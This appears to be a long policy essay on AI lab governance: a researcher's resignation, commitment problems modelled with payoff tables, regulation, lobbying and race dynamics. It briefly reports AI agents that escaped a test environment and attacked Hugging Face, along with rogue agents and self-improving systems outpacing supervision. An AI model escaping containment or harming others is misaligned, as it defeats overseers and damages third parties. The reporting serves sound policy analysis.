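Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*. He called entering this race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders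 Fear It Could Kill Us*. He was objecting to who is deciding as well as to the risk, so his objection would still apply if Anthropic's judgment of the risk were correct.

He did not accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing ahead. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction. He feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and he suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

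Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had limited time to see how it works. He left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, which makes it hard to say he was trying to raise the company's value, although he still holds equity in OpenAI.

His colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was making an honest effort but conceded that it still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that he also said the risk from present models was low. Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher there, who said he was speaking only for himself, says in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, that companies keep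 building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Such probabilities are personal guesses, and plenty of serious researchers give far lower ones, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is better evidence, because it concerns his own job. It partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who think present methods will fail, but Hubinger says only that his team isn't clearly on track to succeed.

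The company's official answer was more guarded. A spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. They added that the world would benefit from "a lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models". Coxon could accept all of that and still object, because his complaint was about what Anthropic does while no such arrangement exists. A few days later Amodei himself called for the industry to slow down.

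### Should safety researchers work at the labs?

Coxon asked other lab researchers whether they should stay quiet because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. People who worry about AI have long disagreed about this. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, because its job board listed positions at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, including some ordinary product or IT support jobs. Ellen argued that readers would assume the work reduced the danger, and that nobody had warned them about the labs' part in the race. The nonprofit removed one engineering job and kept most of the rest.

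People who defended working at labs told Ellen that somebody who cares about safety should know what goes on inside, even if they can't change it. Researchers who build more capable models may take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried about it. An employee can also expose reckless behaviour, which an outsider may never hear about. These are decent reasons to take a safety job, but weak reasons to work as a product engineer, whose main contribution is a better product.

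Opponents think that participation also weakens the call for a halt. When a company sells a product that it says could cause extinction, listeners have a reason to doubt the warning. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that critics see such warnings as hype meant to raise valuations and invite regulation that favours the biggest companies. Staff who fear a catastrophe may keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares, or because they hope to have more influence later. Ellen asks when, if not now, they intend to resist.

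In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, by Nolan's count, signed a letter calling for tools to slow down AI development deliberately. A halt would probably need such people, because governments can't easily write or enforce a limit on training without help from people who know how labs train models. Speaking out has risks, though. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue AI agents. An OpenAI executive said she didn't know whether that was the reason for the firings, and that the company has strong policies against retaliation.

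Insiders' warnings do get attention. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while a similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg cautions that the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon is right. Public anger about data centres had already made people receptive, and repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible.

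Attention hasn't yet led to a halt. Deogin's joke post professed high confidence that governments would "take decisive action" if researchers publicly quit and put the risk of doom above 10%. Seventeen months later, Coxon quit and Hubinger put the risk above 10%. On 5 October 2026 Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering bills to reward whistleblowers and to require outside checks on some AI systems before anyone deploys them in the city. According to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, he said that a proposed "kill switch" might help in the short term, but that "we need some kind of slowdown on the frontier model development". A city council can't impose a slowdown on the whole industry. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* reports that Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team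 that tests models for dangerous abilities, told the same hearing that his company welcomed "smart regulation".

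## The case for outside control: good intentions are not enough

People who want outside control of the labs expect, as Coxon does, that competition will make even a sincere company cut corners. They can accept that a careful lab is better than a careless one, but they doubt that sincerity is enough to make a company keep its word when doing so could ruin it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Dario Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to put off selling Anthropic's shares to the public. The prospectus for that sale, as reported in the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, shows that Anthropic has committed roughly $500 billion to chip and data centre deals it can't cancel, some of which run for ten years. Those commitments put the company under pressure to bring in a lot of revenue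 every year, even when its safety team wants to stop.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on the OpenAI board that tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies can't govern themselves. OpenAI had tried harder than most to govern itself, by putting a nonprofit board in charge of a business. According to The Digital Speaker's summary, *The Illusion of Self-Governance*, they argued that the profit motive still compromised the board's oversight, and that no AI company can reliably put the public ahead of its shareholders without outside regulation.

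That is a big conclusion to draw from one company, and Toner and McCauley were on the losing side of the dispute there. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive but couldn't make the dismissal last. A better designed board might have, but the case still suggests that formal power inside a company may not be enough.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that society should look for trustworthiness instead of pursuing the common aim of more trust, because trusting people who don't deserve it is a mistake. In *Perverting Trust* (2011), O'Neill adds that we have to judge trustworthiness "in specific matters", because general attitudes of trust or suspicion are seldom much help.

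A company that reliably publishes its research might not reliably give up a valuable model. Outsiders need to judge whether an AI lab would stop training when its tests looked bad and a rival was two months behind. Years of good behaviour in easier situations are only weak evidence that it would.

The political theorist Russell Hardin argued that I trust you when I think you have an interest in looking after my interests, usually because you want our relationship to continue. He called this "encapsulated interest". A lab's paying customers can trust it in this way to keep its service running, because it wants to keep their business. People who never buy anything from the lab have much less influence over it, but an AI catastrophe would kill them too.

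The founders would die in a disaster too, but their interests only partly coincide with everyone else's. Hardin didn't think a coincidence of interests was enough for trust in any case. A founder who takes a 5% risk of disaster might also get enormous wealth, fame and a place in history, while most people would bear the same risk for a much smaller share of the reward. The founder can therefore sincerely want humanity to survive and still accept odds that the rest of humanity would refuse.

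### Why the reasons for a promise change

In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling observes that some of the threats countries make are persuasive in themselves, while others sound like bluffs unless somebody makes them persuasive. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had first calculated whether it was the right policy. Declaring war over Germany's attack on Poland was a more calculated decision, so the threat to do it was easier to doubt beforehand.

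A lab's promise not to release a model that insults its customers is like the threat to fight on the beaches. The lab would obviously keep it. A promise to give up its best model because of an uncertain danger needs much more support, because of a problem that economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if the person making it will have good reason to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out. For a lab, this could happen in five steps:

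1. The lab promises to stop if its models become too dangerous. No model is close to the threshold, so the promise costs almost nothing, and it attracts recruits and goodwill.
2. The lab raises money and orders chips on the expectation that it will keep selling better models.
3. A model reaches the threshold. Some of the abilities that make it dangerous also make it valuable, and rivals are close behind.
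4. The lab has already had most of the benefit of its promise. It now compares what it would lose by stopping with what it would lose by breaking its word.
5. If the lab itself judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, it can interpret an unclear test generously, or rewrite the promise, without ever openly breaking it.

Nobody has to lie at any point. The people who made the promise may have fully expected to keep it.

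A rival makes this worse. Suppose labs A and B have both promised to stop at the threshold and have just reached it. The invented figures below show each outcome's value to A, then to B, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A continues** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If lab B stops, lab A gets 6 by stopping and 8 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by stopping and 3 by continuing. A therefore gets 2 more by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each by keeping their promises. Damage to their reputations might deter them, but only if the harm to a lab exceeded the 2 it gains by continuing.

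Now suppose both labs are sincere and think a joint halt would be better than winning the race. The value each places on both stopping rises from 6 to 9. Each still prefers continuing to stopping alone, because it believes a careful lab at the frontier does some good. If A thinks B will stop with probability *q*, stopping is worth 9*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to A and continuing is worth 8*q* + 3(1 − *q*). Stopping is better only if *q* is more than two-thirds. If each lab thinks there is an even chance the other will stop, both will continue, even though both would prefer a joint halt.

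Real labs know little about each other's intentions. When Altman was asked in November 2026 whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing", according to TheWrap. He called racing in this "fog of war" a bad thing.

The example leaves out that labs deal with each other repeatedly. Rivals who face the same choice many times can learn to cooperate, since each can punish the other for cheating. That might work for ordinary product releases, but it would work less well for a threshold so dangerous that crossing it once would leave no chance to punish the lab that cheated.

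Collins argues in *Strategic moves and commitment* that a commitment must be observable and irreversible to be effective. In his example, two drivers are heading towards each other and one removes the steering wheel. Anthropic's contracts with its chip suppliers come close to this standard, since it has to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them. Its promises about safety have so far been less binding than these contracts.

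### Why companies ask for limits on themselves

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of several labs called for limits on their own industry. VandeHei and Allen (2026) concluded in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the builders don't trust themselves to control what they are making. The example gives a less dramatic explanation, which is that a lab can race and still sincerely want a rule against racing. If a law fined any lab 3 for continuing, each lab would get 5 or 0 by continuing and 6 or 1 by stopping, depending on what the other did. Both would stop, and both would be better off than without the law.

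Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between the pace of progress and the state of safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants compulsory rules because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public. He described Anthropic's own steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

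One of those experiments fits the theory quite well. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on later models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. The company is apparently willing to wait much longer if its rivals have to as well.

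Amodei argues that a full halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This kind of promise worries advocates of outside control because Anthropic would decide whether its beliefs had changed, at a time when changing them would be extremely expensive.

Others want stronger rules than he does. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent work on international legal rules. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa,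 told Global News that a voluntary declaration Canada had just signed would fail without regulators to follow it up: "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

### What could replace trust

Slantchev (2014) explains in *Credible Commitments* that people can make their commitments believable by giving up some freedom of action or changing their own future payoffs. Labs could do a little of this themselves, but outsiders can do it more reliably, through law, liability, audits or shared rules.

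A law would have to let someone stop a lab before harm occurred, and it would have to cover training and internal use as well as sales, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. Amodei's proposal would allow regulators to block all three. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that he compares the regulators' job to aircraft inspection. But he proposes no values for the danger thresholds, which he leaves to a qualified agency, and those values would determine whether regulators ever blocked anything.

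The law would also have to bind every lab that could take the lead. If it bound only A, A would stop and get 1 while B continued and got 8. Fauchet (2026) makes the same point about countries in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, and thinks limits will fail without a global agreement.

Liability leaves a lab free to continue but makes it pay for the damage. To change the lab's decision, the expected payment has to be larger than the gain from taking the risk, which is 2 in the example. If there were only a 25% chance that a court would hold the lab responsible, the payment would have to be more than 8, which is everything the lab could make by continuing alone. A real catastrophe could easily cost more than the company owned, and after extinction no one would be left to bring a lawsuit.

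Liability is therefore better suited to harms that are serious but survivable. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over a July 2026 incident in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. TheWrap reports that the suit alleges OpenAI failed to contain experimental systems, and that the company disputes this. An earlier California bill would have covered "critical harm" such as damage of at least $500 million, but it failed in 2024 after fierce lobbying by the technology industry (Pistor, 2024).

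Outside auditors need enough access to see what is happening and enough skill to understand it. They also need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the lab, and somebody with the power to act on what they find. Karpf doubts that evaluators invited in by a company would have all of this. He argues that bank supervisors can work alongside a bank's staff because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company's staff to eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the result would resemble the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the energy company's fraud. O'Neill worries, according to a Global Player programme note, that clumsy accountability schemes can encourage untrustworthy behaviour. A lab that must pass a particular test, for example, may concentrate on passing it.

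Rivals could also agree on rules among themselves. Fauchet reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers stay below shared capability limits until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. The labs would need a way to check each other's compliance and penalize violations. Governments might also have to permit this, since competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to hold back products as collusion.

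The Paris call for AI safety and security, the declaration that Martin-Bariteau criticised, is a modest start. Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other companies agreed to some independent testing, to early warnings and to shutting down systems that go wrong. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments haven't signed, and that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the declaration. In the example, the declaration may raise each lab's estimate of *q* without changing the payoffs.

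### Would governments do any better?

Regulators know less about frontier models than the labs do. Toner herself described to the Senate, in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), a gap between discussions inside and outside leading AI companies. An official who doesn't understand a safety test might approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one.

Advocates of outside control can reply that an inspector doesn't need to know how to design an aircraft, because the law can make the manufacturer prove that it is safe. This works because engineers broadly agree on what a safe aircraft looks like. Nobody knows what would prove a superintelligence safe, so an honest inspector might have to refuse every application. That would satisfy supporters of a ban, but presumably not Amodei. The labs' superior knowledge doesn't help them much with this problem, since Evan Hubinger concedes that Anthropic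 has no plan for aligning such a system.

Governments might also be worse custodians of the technology than companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. In *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, Ojha warns that AI systems might work very efficiently for institutions that can already coerce people.

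A power to forbid a model is much less dangerous than a power to use it, and a law could grant the first without the second. Ojha notes that Amodei has also suggested limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons, stronger privacy protections and safeguards on government use of AI. These would help in a country whose courts can restrain its government. They wouldn't stop governments from racing each other, and A and B in the example could just as well be the United States and China.

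Rules may also arrive too late. Suleyman wrote in *The AI power paradox* (2023) that AI's complexity and speed would make it "almost impossible" for governments to make relevant rules at a reasonable pace. Legislation in the United States has largely stalled, although Stanton thinks this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). If an agency were given authority over the thresholds, it could update them without a new law each time. Londono sees promise in a voluntary standard that the White House and leading companies released (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). Companies can adopt or abandon such a standard quickly.

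Finally, rules could protect the biggest companies from competition. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of the Axios column, reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs can absorb fixed costs that startups can't. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which partly answers the criticism. But according to the column, smaller models also carry risks, especially if users can download them and remove their safeguards. A law limited to frontier companies would miss those risks, but extending it to small developers would strengthen Sacks's case.

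Google was among the companies that opposed California's bill, according to Pistor. The lobbying against it suggests that large companies don't always welcome rules that are supposed to entrench them. But a different law could still be captured by the industry, particularly if the labs helped to write it.

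## The case that the safety rationale serves the labs themselves

Sacks's complaint about Amodei's proposed law is one version of a wider suspicion that warnings of catastrophe benefit the people who give them. Even sincere warnings could do this, in several ways.

A lab that warns its product might overpower humanity is also advertising how powerful the product is. Such warnings attract staff, because many talented people would rather help prevent a catastrophe than improve a chatbot, and they attract some investors, as Hassabis's warning attracted Musk. They may also draw attention away from other problems, since a senator who spends a hearing on extinction has less time for biased hiring software. Frightened officials may write rules so expensive to follow that only the existing labs can afford to comply. That would be regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own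 advantage.

Anthropic's filing for investors devoted 93 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". WPXI reports that critics have questioned this emphasis because the company presents itself as the logical solution to those risks. But a prospectus is poor evidence of a marketing strategy, since companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

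### Critics who disagree with each other

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, think the warnings exaggerate what AI can do. In a 2021 paper, they and their co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", programs that string likely words together without understanding them. When an open letter in March 2023 asked labs to pause, they replied that talk of powerful digital minds added to the hype. They wanted regulators to deal with harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

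The charge that labs exaggerate the danger has become harder to defend. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first escaped from a test environment. A program doesn't need to understand anything to do that sort of damage. There is also some evidence that attention to catastrophe doesn't crowd out all other AI harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025 and, within weeks, another on companion chatbots.

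In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour and justified it with a civilising mission. She argues that OpenAI's mission attracts talented people and money, helps remove obstacles, and is vague enough for its leaders to reinterpret when they need to. The mission serves these purposes better if the staff believe in it, so evidence that they are sincere doesn't count against her argument.

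Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. In 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would stop companies from releasing models for anyone to download. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was releasing models that way.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying so. The two also have a commercial quarrel over chip exports to China. Pigman (2026) reports in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* that Amodei went to Congress to support a ban on sending Nvidia's powerful chip technology there. Huang had spent months lobbying to allow such exports, and in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its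 H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Sacks made the most specific accusation in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had given a speech comparing the industry to a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and says it is a hammer. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, made the milder criticism that many AI safety organisations had smart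 people who did good technical work but lacked humility about their own biases (quoted in Transformer, *A deal not worth making*).

If a financial interest were enough to discredit a speaker, it would discredit Huang along with Amodei. Gebru and Bender have much less money at stake, but they want stricter rules for AI companies, while Sacks wants lighter ones. The labs' behavior is therefore a more useful test of the accusation. If it were true, they would support only rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, and they would drop a safety position once it started to cost them money. They would also have started worrying about AI only after doing so became profitable.

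### California's two bills

SB 1047, the California bill that failed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols and be honest about them. Anthropic first offered to support the bill if lawmakers changed it. The changes it requested included abolishing the proposed regulator and limiting penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. After lawmakers made many of the changes, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company wasn't certain.

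On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that national security was a federal matter and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). Newsom vetoed the bill.

OpenAI and Google both opposed the bill, which doesn't fit well with the simple theory of regulatory capture. The bill also wasn't much of a barrier to new competitors. Anthropic noted in its letter that the bill would affect "larger entities like Anthropic" while largely exempting smaller companies.

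Anthropic's conduct does fit a subtler theory, that a company will support rules that cost its rivals more than itself. It already had a safety protocol of the kind SB 1047 required, and it noted in its letter that some competitors had none. The changes it asked for would also have left California with less power to step in before a disaster. Anthropic's explanation was that the science was too young for detailed rules, which is reasonable, but a company that simply didn't want a regulator would say the same. A sincere company trying to make its rivals more careful would have supported much the same law, so Anthropic's position on the bill doesn't show whether it was sincere or self-interested.

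A year later California tried again with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. It turned the labs' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field", according to a California State Senate press release. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them.

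While the bill was pending, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to accept as proof of compliance either a safety agreement with a federal agency or the European Union's code of practice for AI. It had already signed up to both. Although it is a large firm itself, OpenAI also made the same argument as Sacks, urging Newsom to spare startups because "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

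OpenAI later changed its position. In August 2026, a month after its agents got into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding monitoring of models during training and testing. This request was aimed at its own recent failure, which counts against the prediction that labs back only rules that hurt their rivals. But OpenAI also had a strong reason to look responsible after the incident.

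### State or federal rules

Most of the recent fighting has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, cites two unnamed people who said that in May 2025 Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. He adds that this angered White House officials at a time when most technology executives were trying to please them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Anthropic later accepted another damaging dispute with the government, over limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. These disputes show that Anthropic does not drop every position that harms its interests.

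OpenAI wants the federal government alone to regulate AI, though federal rules could still be strict. A draft bill from June 2026 would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI, but it would also have required independent audits of the largest labs every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these duties would have applied only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would have exempted startups.

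Altman's testimony is better evidence of a position that changed when it became a burden on OpenAI. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Two years later he told another committee that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. Transformer also cites Senator Cynthia Lummis as saying that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed with her bill to give AI companies immunity from some civil lawsuits. Opposing mandatory approval and supporting immunity look self-interested, but they are ordinary lobbying for fewer constraints and don't look like an incumbent frightening the government into regulating its industry.

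Sacks's claim that Anthropic was behind most state regulation is weaker still. Anthropic does support some of the tougher state laws, including New York's, but it is unlikely to have caused all the state legislation on AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many had nothing to do with catastrophe. The month Sacks made his accusation, Newsom was deciding on bills about children's chatbots and automated employment decisions. States kept passing AI laws in 2026, when Connecticut's governor signed a broad one although the trade group had asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

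A lab also can't easily use fear of AI against its competitors alone. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the federal government moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's own Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. If Anthropic had been scaring officials to hold back its rivals, the plan had backfired.

### Lobbying and election money

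Anthropic first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Infobae reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter (UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*).

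Descriptions of these filings mostly list the subjects a company raised, not what it asked for, so they are a limited guide to its motives. Anthropic's subjects included controls on chip exports and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI discussed safety oversight and protection from competition law for companies that share information. Such protection might let rivals warn each other about a dangerous model, or help them coordinate in ways that hurt customers.

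Election spending is more revealing, because people connected with the two companies have funded opposing sides. Leading the Future, which campaigns for light national rules, is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, and another $100 million was tied to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The companies say they are independent of the political groups, although OpenAI's policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future.

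Anthropic gave company money to the other side, donating $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stricter rules. It said that vast resources were flowing to groups opposing such rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million the group had raised. Amodei gave $1 million himself (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

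The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in the June primary, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the campaign angered OpenAI's employees so much that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Across the midterms, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he complained that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

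The AI industry has spent over $100 million fighting itself, which it would hardly do if it were united in using fear to write its own rules. Still, Public First helped elect Wiener, who wrote both California bills, to Congress. Voters have reason to be suspicious when a company pays to elect the people who will regulate it, even if it says it wants strict rules. Those legislators may later have to decide whether Anthropic has broken the law.

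### Belief and interest together

The prediction about timing fits the evidence worst. Legg was writing about the danger in 2009, before DeepMind existed, and Altman argued the same in private emails before OpenAI had a reputation to protect. There was some money in the subject, because a few rich people already cared about it and some of them funded the first labs, but it would have been an unlikely way to get rich.

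Scientists with no lab to promote share the concern. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and Bengio leads an international scientific report on AI safety. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer to one question was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. Researchers may overrate the importance of their own field, and those who worry may be more likely to answer such a survey, but the labs clearly didn't invent the fear to sell their products.

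These outsiders agree that AI is dangerous, but that is only half of the founding rationale. It doesn't follow that the people who warn of the danger should build AI themselves. Self-interest could easily influence that second step, where the evidence is thin and the conclusion is attractive. Nobody has to change their mind for money, because people who think the danger is a reason to stay away don't start labs. The founders will therefore tend to be people whose fears and ambitions both lead them to build AI.

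The belief can also fade while the company founded partly on it keeps growing. Transformer reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote in October 2025 that the vast majority of his colleagues didn't take the risk of extinction seriously. That is one person's impression, but if he was right, concern about that risk was no longer why most people worked at OpenAI.

Anthropic's founders now have a very large financial interest in the company. Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion when its shares began trading, WPXI reports. He and his co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, although nothing compels them to. Doing so would remove much of the financial motive, but not the wish to control the technology, which Musk suspected in Hassabis and OpenAI's other founders suspected in Musk.

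## Does one more careful lab raise or lower the risk?

Whether a lab makes the world safer or more dangerous depends on what would have happened without it, whatever its founders' motives. Supporters say a careful lab takes the place of a worse one, while opponents say it makes everyone hurry. Both could be right about the same lab, so we have to judge which effect is larger.

### A break-even calculation

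The numbers here are invented. Suppose several developers are racing to build AGI, only the winner can cause a catastrophe, and whoever wins has a 20% chance of causing one. A careful lab then joins the race. It would fail only 10% of the time, and it has a one in three chance of winning. If its rivals carry on exactly as before, the overall risk is:

(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 20%) = 16.7%

So far the careful lab has helped. But suppose the extra competition makes its rivals cut corners, and their chance of failure rises to 25%:

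(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 25%) = 20%

The risk is back where it started, and if the rivals get any worse than this, the careful lab has done harm.

If the careful lab would fail 16% of the time instead of 10%, it breaks even when its arrival raises its rivals' failure rate by two percentage points, to 22%, rather than by five. A lab that is slightly more careful than its rivals therefore lowers the risk only if its arrival barely hurries them.

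Even this is generous to the newcomer. Its own failure rate probably wouldn't stay at 10%, because it is in the race too. A lab might also cause a catastrophe without winning. If every lab can cause one independently, adding a lab with a 5% chance of doing so raises the total risk from 20% to 24% (1 − 0.8 × 0.95), even if it is much safer than the others. To lower the total, it would have to make its rivals safer, bringing their combined risk below about 16%.

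### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition reduces safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

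A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

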